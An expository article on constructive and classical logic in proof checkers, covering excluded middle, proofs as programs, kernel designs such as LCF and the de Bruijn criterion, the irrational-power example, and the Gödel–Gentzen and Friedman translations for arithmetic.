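# Constructive and classical logic in proof checkers, and how far a machine-checked proof can be trusted

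## What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a proof, written out in full in a formal language, obeys the rules of a fixed logic. It is usually part of a proof assistant, the software in which people write such proofs. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived the formal language Automath in the late 1960s, and the project around it produced the first proof checker. The proof assistants in use today include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians have used Coq to check the four-colour theorem, whose earlier proof relied on computer calculations too long to check by hand, and computer scientists have used it to verify a compiler for the C programming language.

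Proof checkers do not all enforce the same logic. Most mathematicians work in classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. Constructive, or intuitionistic, logic does not assume this, and a constructive proof that something exists has to supply a witness, a particular object that fits the description. Some proof assistants grew out of the constructive tradition, but many of their users do classical mathematics in them. So a reader who hears that a computer has checked a theorem has some reason to ask which logic the proof used.

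### A proof, line by line

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a rule. In the mid-1930s the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a system of such rules, natural deduction, which gives each logical word a rule for proving statements that contain it and a rule for using them. For example, someone who has proved both A and B may write down "A and B", and someone who has "A and B" may write down either half. To prove "A implies B", one assumes A and derives B.

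Wadler, in *The Curry-Howard Isomorphism*, has a proof small enough to go through completely. Under the assumption "B and A", it runs:

1. A (the right half of the assumption)
2. B (the left half of the assumption)
3. A and B (lines 1 and 2, joined)

The rule for "implies" then turns these lines into a proof, free of assumptions, that "B and A" implies "A and B".

A machine checks this by matching patterns. For line 1, it confirms that the assumption has the shape "X and Y" and that the line repeats Y symbol for symbol. For line 3, it confirms that lines 1 and 2 come earlier and match the two halves of line 3 in the right order. If line 3 read "A and C", the program would reject the proof. The check does not depend on what A and B stand for, and the program does not have to find the proof. More generally, as Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, no program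 can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement.

### Excluded middle and its equivalents

Classical and constructive logic part ways over "not". Both treat "not P", written ¬P, as short for "P implies ⊥", where ⊥ is some fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, and in both of them anything at all follows from ⊥. Classical logic adds one further principle, which goes by three names depending on how one phrases it:

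- Excluded middle: for every proposition P, either P or ¬P.
- Double-negation elimination: from ¬¬P, infer P.
- Reductio ad absurdum: to prove P, assume ¬P and derive ⊥.

Given the remaining rules, each of these yields the other two. Reductio and double-negation elimination are nearly the same rule in different notation. If we can derive ⊥ from ¬P, the rule for "implies" gives us "¬P implies ⊥", which ¬¬P abbreviates. Double-negation elimination then gives P, which completes the reductio. Conversely, if we have ¬¬P, we can assume ¬P, derive ⊥ immediately, and conclude P by reductio.

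Excluded middle implies double-negation elimination. Suppose ¬¬P. By excluded middle, either P or ¬P holds. If P holds, the proof is done. If ¬P holds, it and ¬¬P together give ⊥, from which anything follows, including P.

Conversely, double-negation elimination implies excluded middle. Assume ¬(P or ¬P). If P held, "P or ¬P" would hold too, contradicting the assumption, so ¬P. But then "P or ¬P" holds by its right half, which is again a contradiction. This proves ¬¬(P or ¬P) without any classical step, and double-negation elimination then gives "P or ¬P".

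That last step applies double-negation elimination to the proposition "P or ¬P", not to P itself. The equivalence therefore holds between the general principles, and double-negation elimination can hold for a single proposition even though excluded middle cannot be proved for it. Excluded middle is not provable in general in constructive logic, but if the logic is consistent, it cannot be refuted for any particular P either, because ¬¬(P or ¬P) is a constructive theorem.

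In Gentzen's system, as Barendregt and Wiedijk present it, constructive and classical logic differ by only one rule, so a checker can offer both with a switch. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the documentation of the small teaching prover Peano Lab, describes such a switch. The ordinary mode rejects every proof that contains a double-negation elimination, while the classical mode accepts the step and leaves it visible in the stored proof.

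One reason to do without excluded middle is that it can prove that something exists without identifying it. Barendregt and Wiedijk give an example using the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes that was open when they wrote. Let P(x) mean "x = 0 and the hypothesis is true, or x = 1 and the hypothesis is false". Excluded middle proves that some x satisfies P(x), but nobody could name that x without settling the hypothesis. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism, blamed excluded middle for this problem. Arend Heyting formulated a logic in 1930 to address Brouwer's objection. In Heyting's logic, a proof of "A or B" guarantees a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof that something has property P guarantees a proof of P(t) for some definite t. Settling the Riemann Hypothesis would not remove the problem, because the example could use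 another open problem instead, or a statement that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

### Proving a negation is not reductio

Proving ¬P by assuming P and deriving ⊥ looks like reductio but is constructive. Since ¬P is defined as P → ⊥, this is just the rule for proving an implication, which holds in both constructive and classical logic. Andrej Bauer, in Mathematics and Computation's *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), complains that mathematicians call both this argument and reductio "proof by contradiction", and that some of them therefore believe constructive proofs may never arrive at an absurdity.

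His example is the irrationality of √2. "Irrational" means "not rational", so the theorem is a negation. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b are integers with no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that a and b have no common factor. Although the proof begins with "suppose" and ends in a contradiction, it never cancels a double negation.

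Reductio does not follow from the rule for proving a negation just by putting ¬P in place of P, though a classical mathematician may argue that this makes the rules interchangeable. Assuming ¬P and deriving ⊥ then proves ¬¬P, and getting from ¬¬P to P is the step in dispute. On paper the difference is hard to spot, partly because authors push the negation inwards. A reductio proof that some x exceeds every value of a function f will open with "suppose that for every x there is a y with f(y) ≥ x", which hardly looks like a negation. In a formal proof the difference is plain, because every step is labelled with its rule. Bauer advises that one can often avoid reductio but generally cannot prove a negation without deriving a contradiction.

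### Proofs as programs

Lean and Rocq, among others, treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a program of that type. A type tells a programming language what sort of data a program takes in and gives back. A University of Maryland course page, *Propositions as Types*, has this example in the language Haskell:

```
conjComm :: (b, a) -> (a, b)
conjComm (p, q) = (q, p)
```

The first line declares that the program takes a pair, with components of types b and a, and returns a pair of types a and b. The second line is the program, which swaps the components. If one reads a pair as "and" and the arrow as "implies", the first line states that "B and A" implies "A and B". The second line is its proof, and it is the three-line proof again: take the assumption apart and put the halves back in the other order. A programmer who forgot to swap, and wrote (p, q) on the right, would get a type error,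 which amounts to a rejected proof. (Haskell itself would make a poor proof checker, because a program that calls itself forever can have any type whatever. Type theories, the formal systems that logicians build on this idea, put restrictions on such programs.)

Wadler's article, also titled *Propositions as Types*, traces the correspondence to Haskell Curry, who noticed in 1934 that function types can be read as provable implications. In 1969 William Howard extended the correspondence to "and" and "or", and proposed new types to match "for all" and "there exists". De Bruijn worked on Automath independently of Howard.

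The correspondence between proofs and programs applies directly to constructive logic. A proof of "A or B" is a value with a tag indicating which of the two it proves. A proof of excluded middle would be a program that, for any proposition P, returns either a proof of P or a function that turns proofs of P into proofs of ⊥. Such a program could decide whether any given computation halts, which the work of Church and Turing in the 1930s ruled out. Users who want classical logic in a type theory usually add it as an axiom, which is a constant declared to have the required type without a program that implements it.

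### Kernels, proof objects and the type of theorems

Instead of writing a long proof one rule at a time, the user of a proof assistant writes a script whose commands, called tactics, search for the individual steps. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, stresses that such a script is only a set of instructions for finding a formal proof, not the proof itself. Tactics, like other programs, have bugs. To keep those bugs harmless, designers leave the decision to accept a proof to the kernel, a small separate part of the system.

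Kernels can be very short. HOL Light's has fewer than 500 lines of code, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, and the checker in Peano Lab has 234. Length matters because a person eventually has to read the code. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, the prover Moore developed with Robert Boyer. For years, Moore said, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them instead of the program.

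The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be trustworthy. Besides the kernel, it includes the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the code that displays the theorem on the screen. Designers have found two ways to keep the part specific to the proof assistant small.

The first is to record the proof in full. The assistant writes out every rule application as a proof object (for the example above, the swapping program), and a separate program checks the object regardless of how the tactics found it. A proof assistant that allows independent checking by a small program satisfies what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion. Lean and Rocq work this way. The main attraction, according to Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), is that someone who thoroughly distrusts the proof can write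 their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. The drawback is that proof objects can fill a computer's memory. Type theories can also make the checker more complex, because they allow it to verify certain equations by calculation, with no proof steps recorded. Barendregt and Wiedijk concede that this conflicts slightly with the demand that the checker be simple.

Robin Milner turned to the other design because memory was limited. His first system, Stanford LCF, ran in 1972 on a shared machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to discard the proof steps and keep only the theorems. A programming language with strict types makes this safe. The system has a special type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions, one for each axiom or rule, can create values of that type. In the running example, one function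 turns the formula "B and A" into the theorem that "B and A" follows from itself. Two others extract the halves, another joins them, and a last one discharges the assumption. A tactic can call these functions in any order, but it cannot produce a theorem any other way, because the language's type checker would reject the code. All theorems share a single type, whatever they assert, so this use of types is unrelated to propositions as types. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this LCF architecture.

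A user of an LCF system has to trust the kernel and the programming language that protects it, because the system keeps no record of the proof for anyone else to examine. Pollack notes that the guarantee depends on properties of the language's definition, not just on those of one compiler. He therefore wants a language with a simple formal semantics, and thinks that Standard ML, which he uses as an example, is perhaps too complicated. Paulson presents the two designs as alternatives, while Pollack recommends LCF style as a good way to write the small independent checker that the de Bruijn criterion calls for. The designs are compatible, because an LCF kernel can also log its steps for another program to replay.

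Neither design helps if another component can report success. A 2026 audit of Lambda Lab, a sibling of Peano Lab, found four defects that together let its interactive proof builder report a finished proof of Peirce's law, "((P implies Q) implies P) implies P", which is provable in classical logic but not in constructive logic. The builder had relied on the tactics to report whether they had succeeded. Peano Lab now keeps the user's original statement and runs the checker against it before reporting a proof.

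### Statement, theory, checker

A proof checker's verdict always has the form "according to checker C, statement S follows in theory T", where T consists of the logic and any axioms the user has added. Before believing a theorem on the basis of this verdict, one has to ask whether T is acceptable, whether C implements T, and whether S means what its readers think it means. Pollack asks only two questions, whether the text is really a derivation and what theorem it derives, because he starts from a logic that his reader already believes is consistent and suitable. People who disagree about excluded middle disagree about which logic to start from.

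T must at least be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. Even experts can miss an inconsistency. Alonzo Church devised his lambda calculus, the ancestor of today's type theories, as part of a new logic that his students Kleene and Rosser later found inconsistent. Adding axioms carries the same risk, and Lean's documentation warns that the system cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. Consistency alone does not make a theory acceptable to everyone. A constructivist can grant that classical arithmetic is consistent and still object that its existence proofs need not construct the object they claim exists.

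C is software, and even a small program can fail to implement T correctly. For example, it is true that for every number x there is a number y different from x. A checker that carelessly substitutes y for x obtains "there is a y different from y", which is false. Pollack proposes reading the checker and then rechecking the proof with other checkers on other machines. This is his reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that a machine-checked proof can never gain credibility gradually, as ordinary proofs do when mathematicians discuss and reuse them. Independent rechecking seems a fair answer. Pollack admits that it leaves a gap, because trust in the hardware rests on physics, and a formal verification of the whole machine would be another proof too long to read.

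No machine can settle whether S means what was intended, because the intended meaning is informal. A person has to judge that, but Pollack limits what they must read to the formal statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and any outstanding assumptions. They don't need to read the lemmas used in the proof. Paulson would have people read the proof as well, because they can often detect a wrong definition when the steps differ from the argument they expected.

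A published claim can also cover more than the checker verified. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Lean checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications, and programs outside Lean derived the rest by elementary rules, such as chaining one implication to the next. These rules are simple enough that it would be odd to doubt the result, but the programs that applied them belong to the trusted base of the full claim.

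The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a strict procedure for proofs whose source may be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. The user writes S in a trusted file, a sandbox isolates the code that builds the proof, and one or more checkers replay the result outside the sandbox. The manual lists the assumptions this procedure still depends on. Lean's logic must be sound, which concerns T. The sandbox and the comparison tool must work, and the checkers must not share a bug, which concerns C. The user must also have written S without mistakes. Adding another checker reduces only the risk of a shared bug.

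## One theorem, two proofs: an irrational power that is rational

The choice of logic can decide whether a checker accepts a proof even when nobody doubts the theorem. A standard example is the theorem that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. The classical proof looks at √2^√2, which is either rational or irrational:

- If √2^√2 is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2.
- If √2^√2 is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then a^b = √2^(√2·√2) = √2² = 2, which is rational.

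Either way a suitable pair exists. But anyone who asks for the pair gets two candidates and no means of choosing between them.

### The step a constructive checker rejects

Metamath is a proof checker whose users maintain a classical library, the Metamath Proof Explorer, and a separate constructive one. In the classical library, *2irrexpq* (2022) carries out this argument in 48 steps. The last step joins the two cases, using a lemma that infers Q from "P implies Q" and "¬P implies Q". This lemma is as strong as excluded middle. If we replace Q with "P or ¬P", both premises hold trivially, and the lemma yields "P or ¬P" for any P. A constructive checker would therefore reject the step.

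It would have stopped earlier, at step 6, because of how the contributor arranged the cases. The formal proof splits on a conjunction of claims, that √2 is irrational (listed twice, for a and for b) and that √2^√2 is rational. Step 6 turns the denial of this conjunction into "at least one of these claims is false", but in constructive logic, refuting a conjunction does not identify which part is false. This step is easy to repair because √2 is provably irrational, so only the claim about √2^√2 can fail. The final case split is harder to remove, because a constructive proof of it would have to establish whether √2^√2 is rational.

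### What the same argument still proves

Suppose that a^b were irrational for all irrational a and b. Then √2^√2 would be irrational, because √2 is. By the same supposition, (√2^√2)^√2 would also be irrational. But this number equals (√2)^2 = 2, which is rational, so the supposition is false.

The computer scientist Robert Harper gave this version in a comment on *Constructive gem* (2009), Andrej Bauer's post on Mathematics and Computation. It makes no case split on whether √2^√2 is rational. It proves a negation, that it is impossible for no such pair to exist, so a constructive checker accepts it. Concluding that such a pair exists requires cancelling a double negation. Harper observes that classical mathematicians treat the two statements as interchangeable, although people react differently when they hear them.

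### Excluded middle is irrefutable

Something similar holds for excluded middle itself. The derivation of excluded middle from double-negation elimination passed through ¬¬(P or ¬P), which is a constructive theorem for any P. The constructive library has a three-step proof of it, Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *nnexmid* (2019). Written as a program, the earlier derivation takes two lines of Haskell:

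```
irrefutable :: (Either p (p -> Void) -> Void) -> Void
irrefutable k = k (Right (\x -> k (Left x)))
```

Here `Either` stands for "or", and `Void`, a type without values, stands for ⊥. The input k is a supposed refutation of "P or ¬P", a function that turns any proof of that statement into a contradiction. The program has to use k to produce a contradiction. It first calls k with a proof of the right-hand side, ¬P. This proof is a function that takes any proof x of P and produces a contradiction by calling k again, this time with x as a proof of the left-hand side, P.

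So the program first returns "¬P" and changes its answer if someone proves P. The argument about irrational powers works the same way, with P as "√2^√2 is rational". The first answer is a = √2^√2 and b = √2. If someone proved that √2^√2 is rational, the answer would change to a = b = √2, and that proof would justify the new pair. Cody Roux, in another comment on Bauer's post, compares the classical proof to a car sold with a guarantee, where the dealer has to supply a working car only if the buyer tries the first one and it fails to start. Roux gives the two pairs in the opposite order.

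All this concerns one proposition at a time. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem nndc* (2019) warns that the general principle, "for every P, P or ¬P", is not irrefutable in the same sense, because intuitionistic logic has models in which it is false. Brouwer's analysis, in which every function from the real numbers to the real numbers is continuous, gives an idea of how this can happen. If every real number were either negative or not negative, we could define a function that is 0 at the negative numbers and 1 at all the others, which would jump at 0. Brouwer's analysis therefore refutes the claim about all real numbers, even though nobody can exhibit a single number that is neither negative nor not negative.

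### A proof with a witness

One way to make the classical proof constructive is to prove which of its two cases holds. In 1934 Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved a theorem that implies √2^√2 is irrational, as Harvey Mudd College's *Rational Irrational Power* explains. Given a constructive proof of that fact, a constructive checker would accept a = √2^√2 and b = √2 as the witnesses. But Scott (2005), in *Intuitionists and excluded-middle*, calls the irrationality of √2^√2 hard to prove and points out that other explicit pairs need only fairly elementary arguments.

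The pair a = √2 and b = log₂9 is one of them. Since √2 = 2^(1/2), and half of log₂9 is log₂3,

√2^(log₂9) = 2^(log₂3) = 3.

We still have to show that both numbers are irrational. Bauer's example of a proof of a negation already showed this for √2. For log₂9, suppose that it equals m/n, where m and n are positive integers. Then 2^m = 9^n, which is impossible because 2^m is even and 9^n is odd. This is also a proof of a negation, so both arguments are valid in constructive logic.

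A reader of Bauer's post objected that this proof might only look constructive, since excluded middle could be hiding in the laws of exponents and logarithms. Bauer replied that constructive textbooks develop those laws without surprises. The constructive library gives a more direct answer. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem 2irrexpq* (2022) proves the theorem with these witnesses and lists every axiom on which the proof depends, down to the axioms for real numbers. The list does not include ax-3, the axiom from which the classical library gets excluded middle. (It allows one to infer "Q implies P" from "¬P implies ¬Q".)

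*2irrexpqALT* (2022), in the classical Metamath Proof Explorer, is almost line for line the same proof, but its axiom list does include ax-3. The proof is no less constructive, but it uses lemmas about real numbers and logarithms from a library whose contributors had no reason to avoid the axiom. An axiom audit lists everything that one derivation and its lemmas rely on, which can include an axiom the theorem does not need.

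Bauer argues that the classical proof uses excluded middle only to cover for our ignorance about √2^√2, and that constructive thinking should be the default because it gives simpler and more concrete mathematics. The classical proof seems to leave people unsure what it establishes. One commenter mistakenly thought it proved more than the constructive version, namely that a and b could both be algebraic (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients), which Gelfond and Schneider's theorem rules out. Stolzenberg (2007), in *the power of nonconstructive reasoning*, recalls a lecture at which the constructive proof was apparently expected to be harder, messier and not worth the effort. He also reconstructs an observation that the American analyst Errett Bishop made around 1970. Since (2^x)^(1/x) = 2, any irrational x for which 2^x is also irrational gives a pair, a = 2^x and b = 1/x, and all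 but countably many real numbers x meet this condition.

This is only limited support for Bauer's moral, because the theorem is an unusually favourable case. Some other classical existence theorems have no constructive proof as stated. For example, the intermediate value theorem implies that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between, but there is no general method for finding where.

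In constructive logic, "irrational" can mean two things. A number can be "not rational", which is a negation, or it can be apart from every rational number, which means that one can give a positive lower bound on its distance from each of them. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem sqrt2irrap* (2021) proves the second, stronger property for √2. The property holds because, for positive integers p and q, 2q² and p² are never equal, so they differ by at least 1, and hence √2 differs from p/q by at least 1/(q²(√2 + p/q)). Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *2irrexpqap* (2024) proves the whole theorem in this stronger sense, with the same a and b.

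### How constructivists read "or" and "there exists"

The rules of constructive logic fit an account of the logical words that goes back to Brouwer, Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov reading, which nLab's *intuitionistic logic* traces to a 1932 paper by Kolmogorov and a 1956 book by Heyting, explains each word by what counts as a proof of a statement containing it:

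- A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B, together with an indication of which.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So a proof of ¬A is a method that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction.
- A proof of "F(x) for all x" is a method that turns any given x into a proof of F(x).
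- A proof of "there exists x such that F(x)" is a particular object t and a proof of F(t).

On this reading, a proof of the theorem must contain two numbers, a proof that each is irrational, and a proof that the first raised to the second is rational. The proof with log₂9 contains all of these, but the case split on √2^√2 does not. A proof of excluded middle would have to be a program that can decide any statement, which Church and Turing's work ruled out.

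The reading does not define "method". *What can we mean?* (Restall, 2024) describes the same account in terms of "grounds" for propositions and makes a similar point, that philosophers may ask what a ground is but designers of proof assistants do not have to. The designers need only the structural rules for combining grounds, which type theory supplies.

### Case splits that remain available

Constructive mathematicians often argue by cases on whether a proposition P holds, but they need a proof of "P or ¬P" for that particular P. A proposition with such a proof is called decidable. For example, equality of two natural numbers is decidable because one can compare them. Taylor's *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* gives the example of lists, each of which is either empty or has a first element. Reductio is also constructively valid for decidable propositions, because getting from ¬¬P to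 P requires excluded middle only for P.

Whether a number is rational is sometimes decidable. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem zprmlogbap* (2026) proves that the logarithm of a positive whole number X to a prime base B is either rational or irrational. The proof divides X by B as many times as possible, which gives X = B^k · m, where B does not divide m. If m = 1, the logarithm is k. If m is greater than 1, the logarithm is irrational. With B = 2, X = 8 gives m = 1 and logarithm 3, while X = 9 gives m = 9, so log₂9 is irrational. A constructive checker accepts this case split because a short calculation decides which case holds. No number of calculated digits of √2^√2 would settle whether it is rational.

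Decidability does not carry over from numbers to sets of numbers. Intuitionistic Logic Explorer's *Theorem nnregexmid* (2019) shows that excluded middle follows if every set of natural numbers that has a member has a least member. Take any proposition P, and form the set that contains 1, and contains 0 exactly when P is true. This set has a member, so by assumption it has a least one. If the least member is 0, then P is true, and if it is 1, then P is false. Since it is decidable whether a number is 0 or 1, this proves "P or ¬P" for every P.

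### The dispute over excluded middle

Brouwer first argued in 1907 that mathematicians who use excluded middle claim knowledge they don't have. Taylor explains the objection with a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … of 0s and 1s, in which every known term is 0 but later terms depend on an unsolved problem, such as whether a certain pattern occurs in the digits of π. Let u be the sum of all the numbers aₙ/2ⁿ. We can calculate u as accurately as we like, but until somebody solves the problem, we don't know whether u is zero or positive. We therefore can't write down even the first digit of 1 − u, which might be exactly 1 or slightly less. Brouwer regarded mathematics as a mental construction, so for him there was no further fact about u to discover.

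The German mathematician David Hilbert rejected this view, writing that to prohibit excluded middle and existence statements would be "tantamount to relinquishing the science of mathematics altogether". His prediction has not held up well. Taylor's book develops logic and algebra without excluded middle and, he claims, without noticeable inconvenience. Hilbert was closer to right about analysis, since Taylor concedes that most of the usual properties of the real numbers depend on excluded middle.

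Bishop showed how much of analysis could be done constructively. According to Taylor, he changed the definitions where necessary and proved the traditional theorems as well as possible, instead of dwelling on counterexamples as Brouwer had. Bishop was concerned with computation. In a passage that Restall quotes, Bishop and Douglas Bridges consider the classical theorem that every non-empty bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound. If the theorem were constructively valid, they remark, we could compute that bound to any desired accuracy. Greenman (2016), in *Meaningful Distinctions*, traces Bishop's maxim "Meaningful distinctions deserve to be maintained" to an essay on contemporary mathematics. The distinction between having a pair of numbers and knowing that there cannot fail to be one is a good candidate for a distinction worth maintaining.

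Beginning in 1959, the British philosopher Michael Dummett argued for constructive logic from the meaning of the logical words. Roughly, he held that the rule for proving a statement fixes its meaning, and that the rule for using it should let us conclude no more than its proof established. The constructive rules meet this standard, but double-negation elimination does not. Dummett thought that accepting it meant accepting realism, the view that statements are true or false whether or not anyone could find out. If so, realists and their opponents could use constructive logic to argue with each other without begging the question.

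Restall replies, in defense of classical logic, that much of our reasoning aims to settle yes-or-no questions, where ruling out one answer leaves the other. He points out that Dummett reasons this way himself when he calls certain claims "undeniable" and plainly means the reader to accept them as true. Restall also shows that if we treat denial as a basic act alongside assertion, and allow people to assert whatever they cannot deny without contradiction, the rules that Dummett considered neutral yield classical logic. A follower of Dummett could fairly answer that this permission is a form of reductio and needs its own justification. Even so, Restall's reply shows that Dummett's argument depends on a prior view of what a proof is.

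Restall adds that constructive reasoners give up the ability to answer "no" when asked whether A holds if they have grounds for neither A nor ¬A. They can say that A is unproved, but that describes the state of knowledge, not the subject they were discussing.

These arguments persuaded few mathematicians to give up excluded middle. Restall credits constructive logic's present foothold in mathematics to proof assistants such as Agda and Lean, whose basic rules are constructive, rather than directly to philosophers. Constructive logic is more established in the software than in people's habits. The Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, includes a Lean version of the √2^√2 proof that begins by opening the library's classical principles. Seewoo Lee, who wrote it, mentions that a proof with logarithms would avoid excluded middle, but he had not yet formalised that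 one.

### A claim about truth, or about proofs?

A constructivist who rejects the √2^√2 proof can still accept the theorem, because the proof with log₂9 establishes it. The constructivist also cannot deny that √2^√2 is either rational or not, because denying any single instance of excluded middle leads to a contradiction. Taylor's policy is to say nothing about a proposition when he can prove neither it nor its negation. For him and for Bishop, doing without excluded middle is a decision about what a proof should provide, and a classical mathematician who wants algorithms can make the same decision without changing philosophy.

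Brouwer went further, since his analysis refutes the claim that every real number is either negative or not negative, which classical mathematicians regard as obvious. But even here the two sides may not be contradicting each other, since classical mathematicians mean something weaker by "or" than Brouwer did. On the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov reading, the claim means that there is a method for telling whether any given real number is negative. Classical mathematicians can agree that there is no such method, because successive approximations to a number may stay close to 0 however long anyone calculates.

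Dummett asks whether that weaker "or" makes sense without realism. Restall argues that it does, because a constructivist can express it. The constructivist can read a classical "A or B" as "A and B are not both false", and a classical claim that something exists as "it is not the case that nothing does". Someone who translates this way can follow classical reasoning without taking on new metaphysical commitments. Under this translation, the √2^√2 argument proves exactly what Harper's version states.

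## Peano and Heyting arithmetic: what dropping excluded middle does and does not protect against

Dropping excluded middle from the arithmetic of the natural numbers does not make it less likely to prove a contradiction. In 1933 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel used this reading of the classical "or" and "there exists" to show how to turn any contradiction in the classical theory into a contradiction in the constructive theory with the same axioms.

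### Two theories with the same axioms

Peano arithmetic is the standard classical theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Selinger (1992), in *Friedman’s A-Translation*, formulates it with a symbol for 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and a symbol for every primitive recursive function. Roughly speaking, these are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before starting them. Addition, multiplication and the test for being prime are all primitive recursive. The axioms are:

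- the usual laws of equality;
- 0 does not come next after any number, and different numbers have different next numbers;
- the equations that define each function, such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y);
- induction: if 0 has a property, and Sx has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

Heyting arithmetic has exactly the same axioms but uses constructive logic. Peano arithmetic therefore proves everything that Heyting arithmetic proves.

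Heyting arithmetic still proves many instances of excluded middle. Induction shows that every number is either 0 or not 0, because this holds for 0 and no successor Sx is 0. Selinger extends this to every formula without quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), since each such formula is equivalent to an equation F(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 with F primitive recursive. A computer can test such a formula for any given numbers. Any statement that Peano arithmetic proves and Heyting arithmetic does not must quantify over all the numbers.

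### The Gödel–Gentzen translation

Gödel's translation, which Gentzen also found, replaces each formula A of arithmetic with a formula A° that is equivalent to A in classical logic. Constable (2014), in *Virtual Evidence*, gives these clauses:

| Formula | Translation |
|---|---|
| s = t | s = t |
| A and B | A° and B° |
| A implies B | A° implies B° |
| ¬A | ¬A° |
| for all x, A(x) | for all x, A°(x) |
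| A or B | ¬(¬A° and ¬B°) |
| there exists x such that A(x) | ¬(for all x, ¬A°(x)) |

The translation changes only "or" and "there exists", though some versions also put ¬¬ in front of every equation. This is unnecessary in arithmetic because, as *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) points out, Heyting arithmetic proves that an equation is equivalent to its double negation.

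For an example, take any program and let F(n) be 0 if the program has halted within n steps, and 1 if it has not. Peano arithmetic proves that the program either halts or runs forever:

there exists n such that F(n) = 0, or for all n, F(n) ≠ 0.

Write B for "for all n, F(n) ≠ 0". The translation leaves B alone, because it contains neither "or" nor "there exists". It turns "there exists n such that F(n) = 0" into ¬(for all n, F(n) ≠ 0), which is ¬B. The clause for "or" then negates both halves and gives

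¬(¬¬B and ¬B).

Heyting arithmetic proves this immediately, since ¬B and ¬¬B contradict each other. The translated theorem is true but doesn't help determine whether the program halts.

Heyting arithmetic also proves A° for every theorem A of Peano arithmetic. We can show this by going through the classical proof line by line. Heyting arithmetic proves the translation of each axiom, and the translation of an induction axiom is also an induction axiom. The constructive rules still hold after translation. The only remaining rule is double-negation elimination, which requires ¬¬A° to imply A°.

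If A is an equation, ¬¬A implies A, and "and", "implies", "not" and "for all" preserve this property. For instance, suppose that A°(x) has the property for every x, and that ¬¬(for all x, A°(x)) holds. For any given x, ¬A°(x) would refute "for all x, A°(x)", contradicting the second assumption. So ¬¬A°(x) holds, and hence A°(x). The corresponding argument fails for "or" and "there exists", which is why the translation has to remove them.

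### No safer against contradiction

Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1. The Gödel–Gentzen translation from classical to constructive arithmetic leaves equations unchanged, so Heyting arithmetic also proves 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, so is Heyting arithmetic. A program could even convert the classical proof into a constructive one, which a constructive checker would accept. For arithmetic, a constructive checker is therefore no safer against contradiction than a classical one.

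This result establishes only relative consistency. It leaves open whether either theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem neither theory can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. But the argument doesn't use excluded middle, so constructivists who already trust Heyting arithmetic have to accept that classical arithmetic is consistent too. Their only remaining objection is that a classical proof that something exists may not provide a witness.

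### Friedman's translation

Even this complaint has little force for Π₂ statements, a large class of statements of the form "for every n there is an m such that F(n, m) = 0", where F is primitive recursive. Selinger's example is that for every n there is a prime m at least as large as n. Peano arithmetic is conservative over Heyting arithmetic for Π₂ statements, which means that Heyting arithmetic proves every Π₂ statement that Peano arithmetic proves.

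Let E be the statement "there is an m such that F(n, m) = 0", for an arbitrary n. By the Gödel–Gentzen translation, if Peano arithmetic proves E, then Heyting arithmetic proves ¬(for all m, F(n, m) ≠ 0), which is constructively equivalent to ¬¬E. We still have to remove the double negation to get a proof of E in Heyting arithmetic.

Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, does this with a second translation. He takes any formula A and replaces every equation in a proof with "this equation or A". The falsehood ⊥ becomes "⊥ or A", which is equivalent to A. The variables that the translated formulas quantify over must not occur freely in A. If Heyting arithmetic proves a formula, it also proves the translated formula. Constructive logic has one rule that treats ⊥ specially, which is that anything follows from it, and this rule still holds after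 the translation because A implies every translated formula.

Now take A to be E itself. We know that Heyting arithmetic proves ¬¬E, which abbreviates

(E implies ⊥) implies ⊥.

In the translation, E takes the place of ⊥. The E that was already there becomes "there is an m such that F(n, m) = 0 or E", which is equivalent to E. So Heyting arithmetic proves

(E implies E) implies E.

Since "E implies E" is trivially true, Heyting arithmetic proves E.

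The proof depends on F(n, m) = 0 being an equation. If the condition on m were instead "for all k, G(n, m, k) = 0", its translation would be "for all k, (G(n, m, k) = 0 or E)". In constructive logic, this does not in general imply that either "for all k, G(n, m, k) = 0" or E holds.

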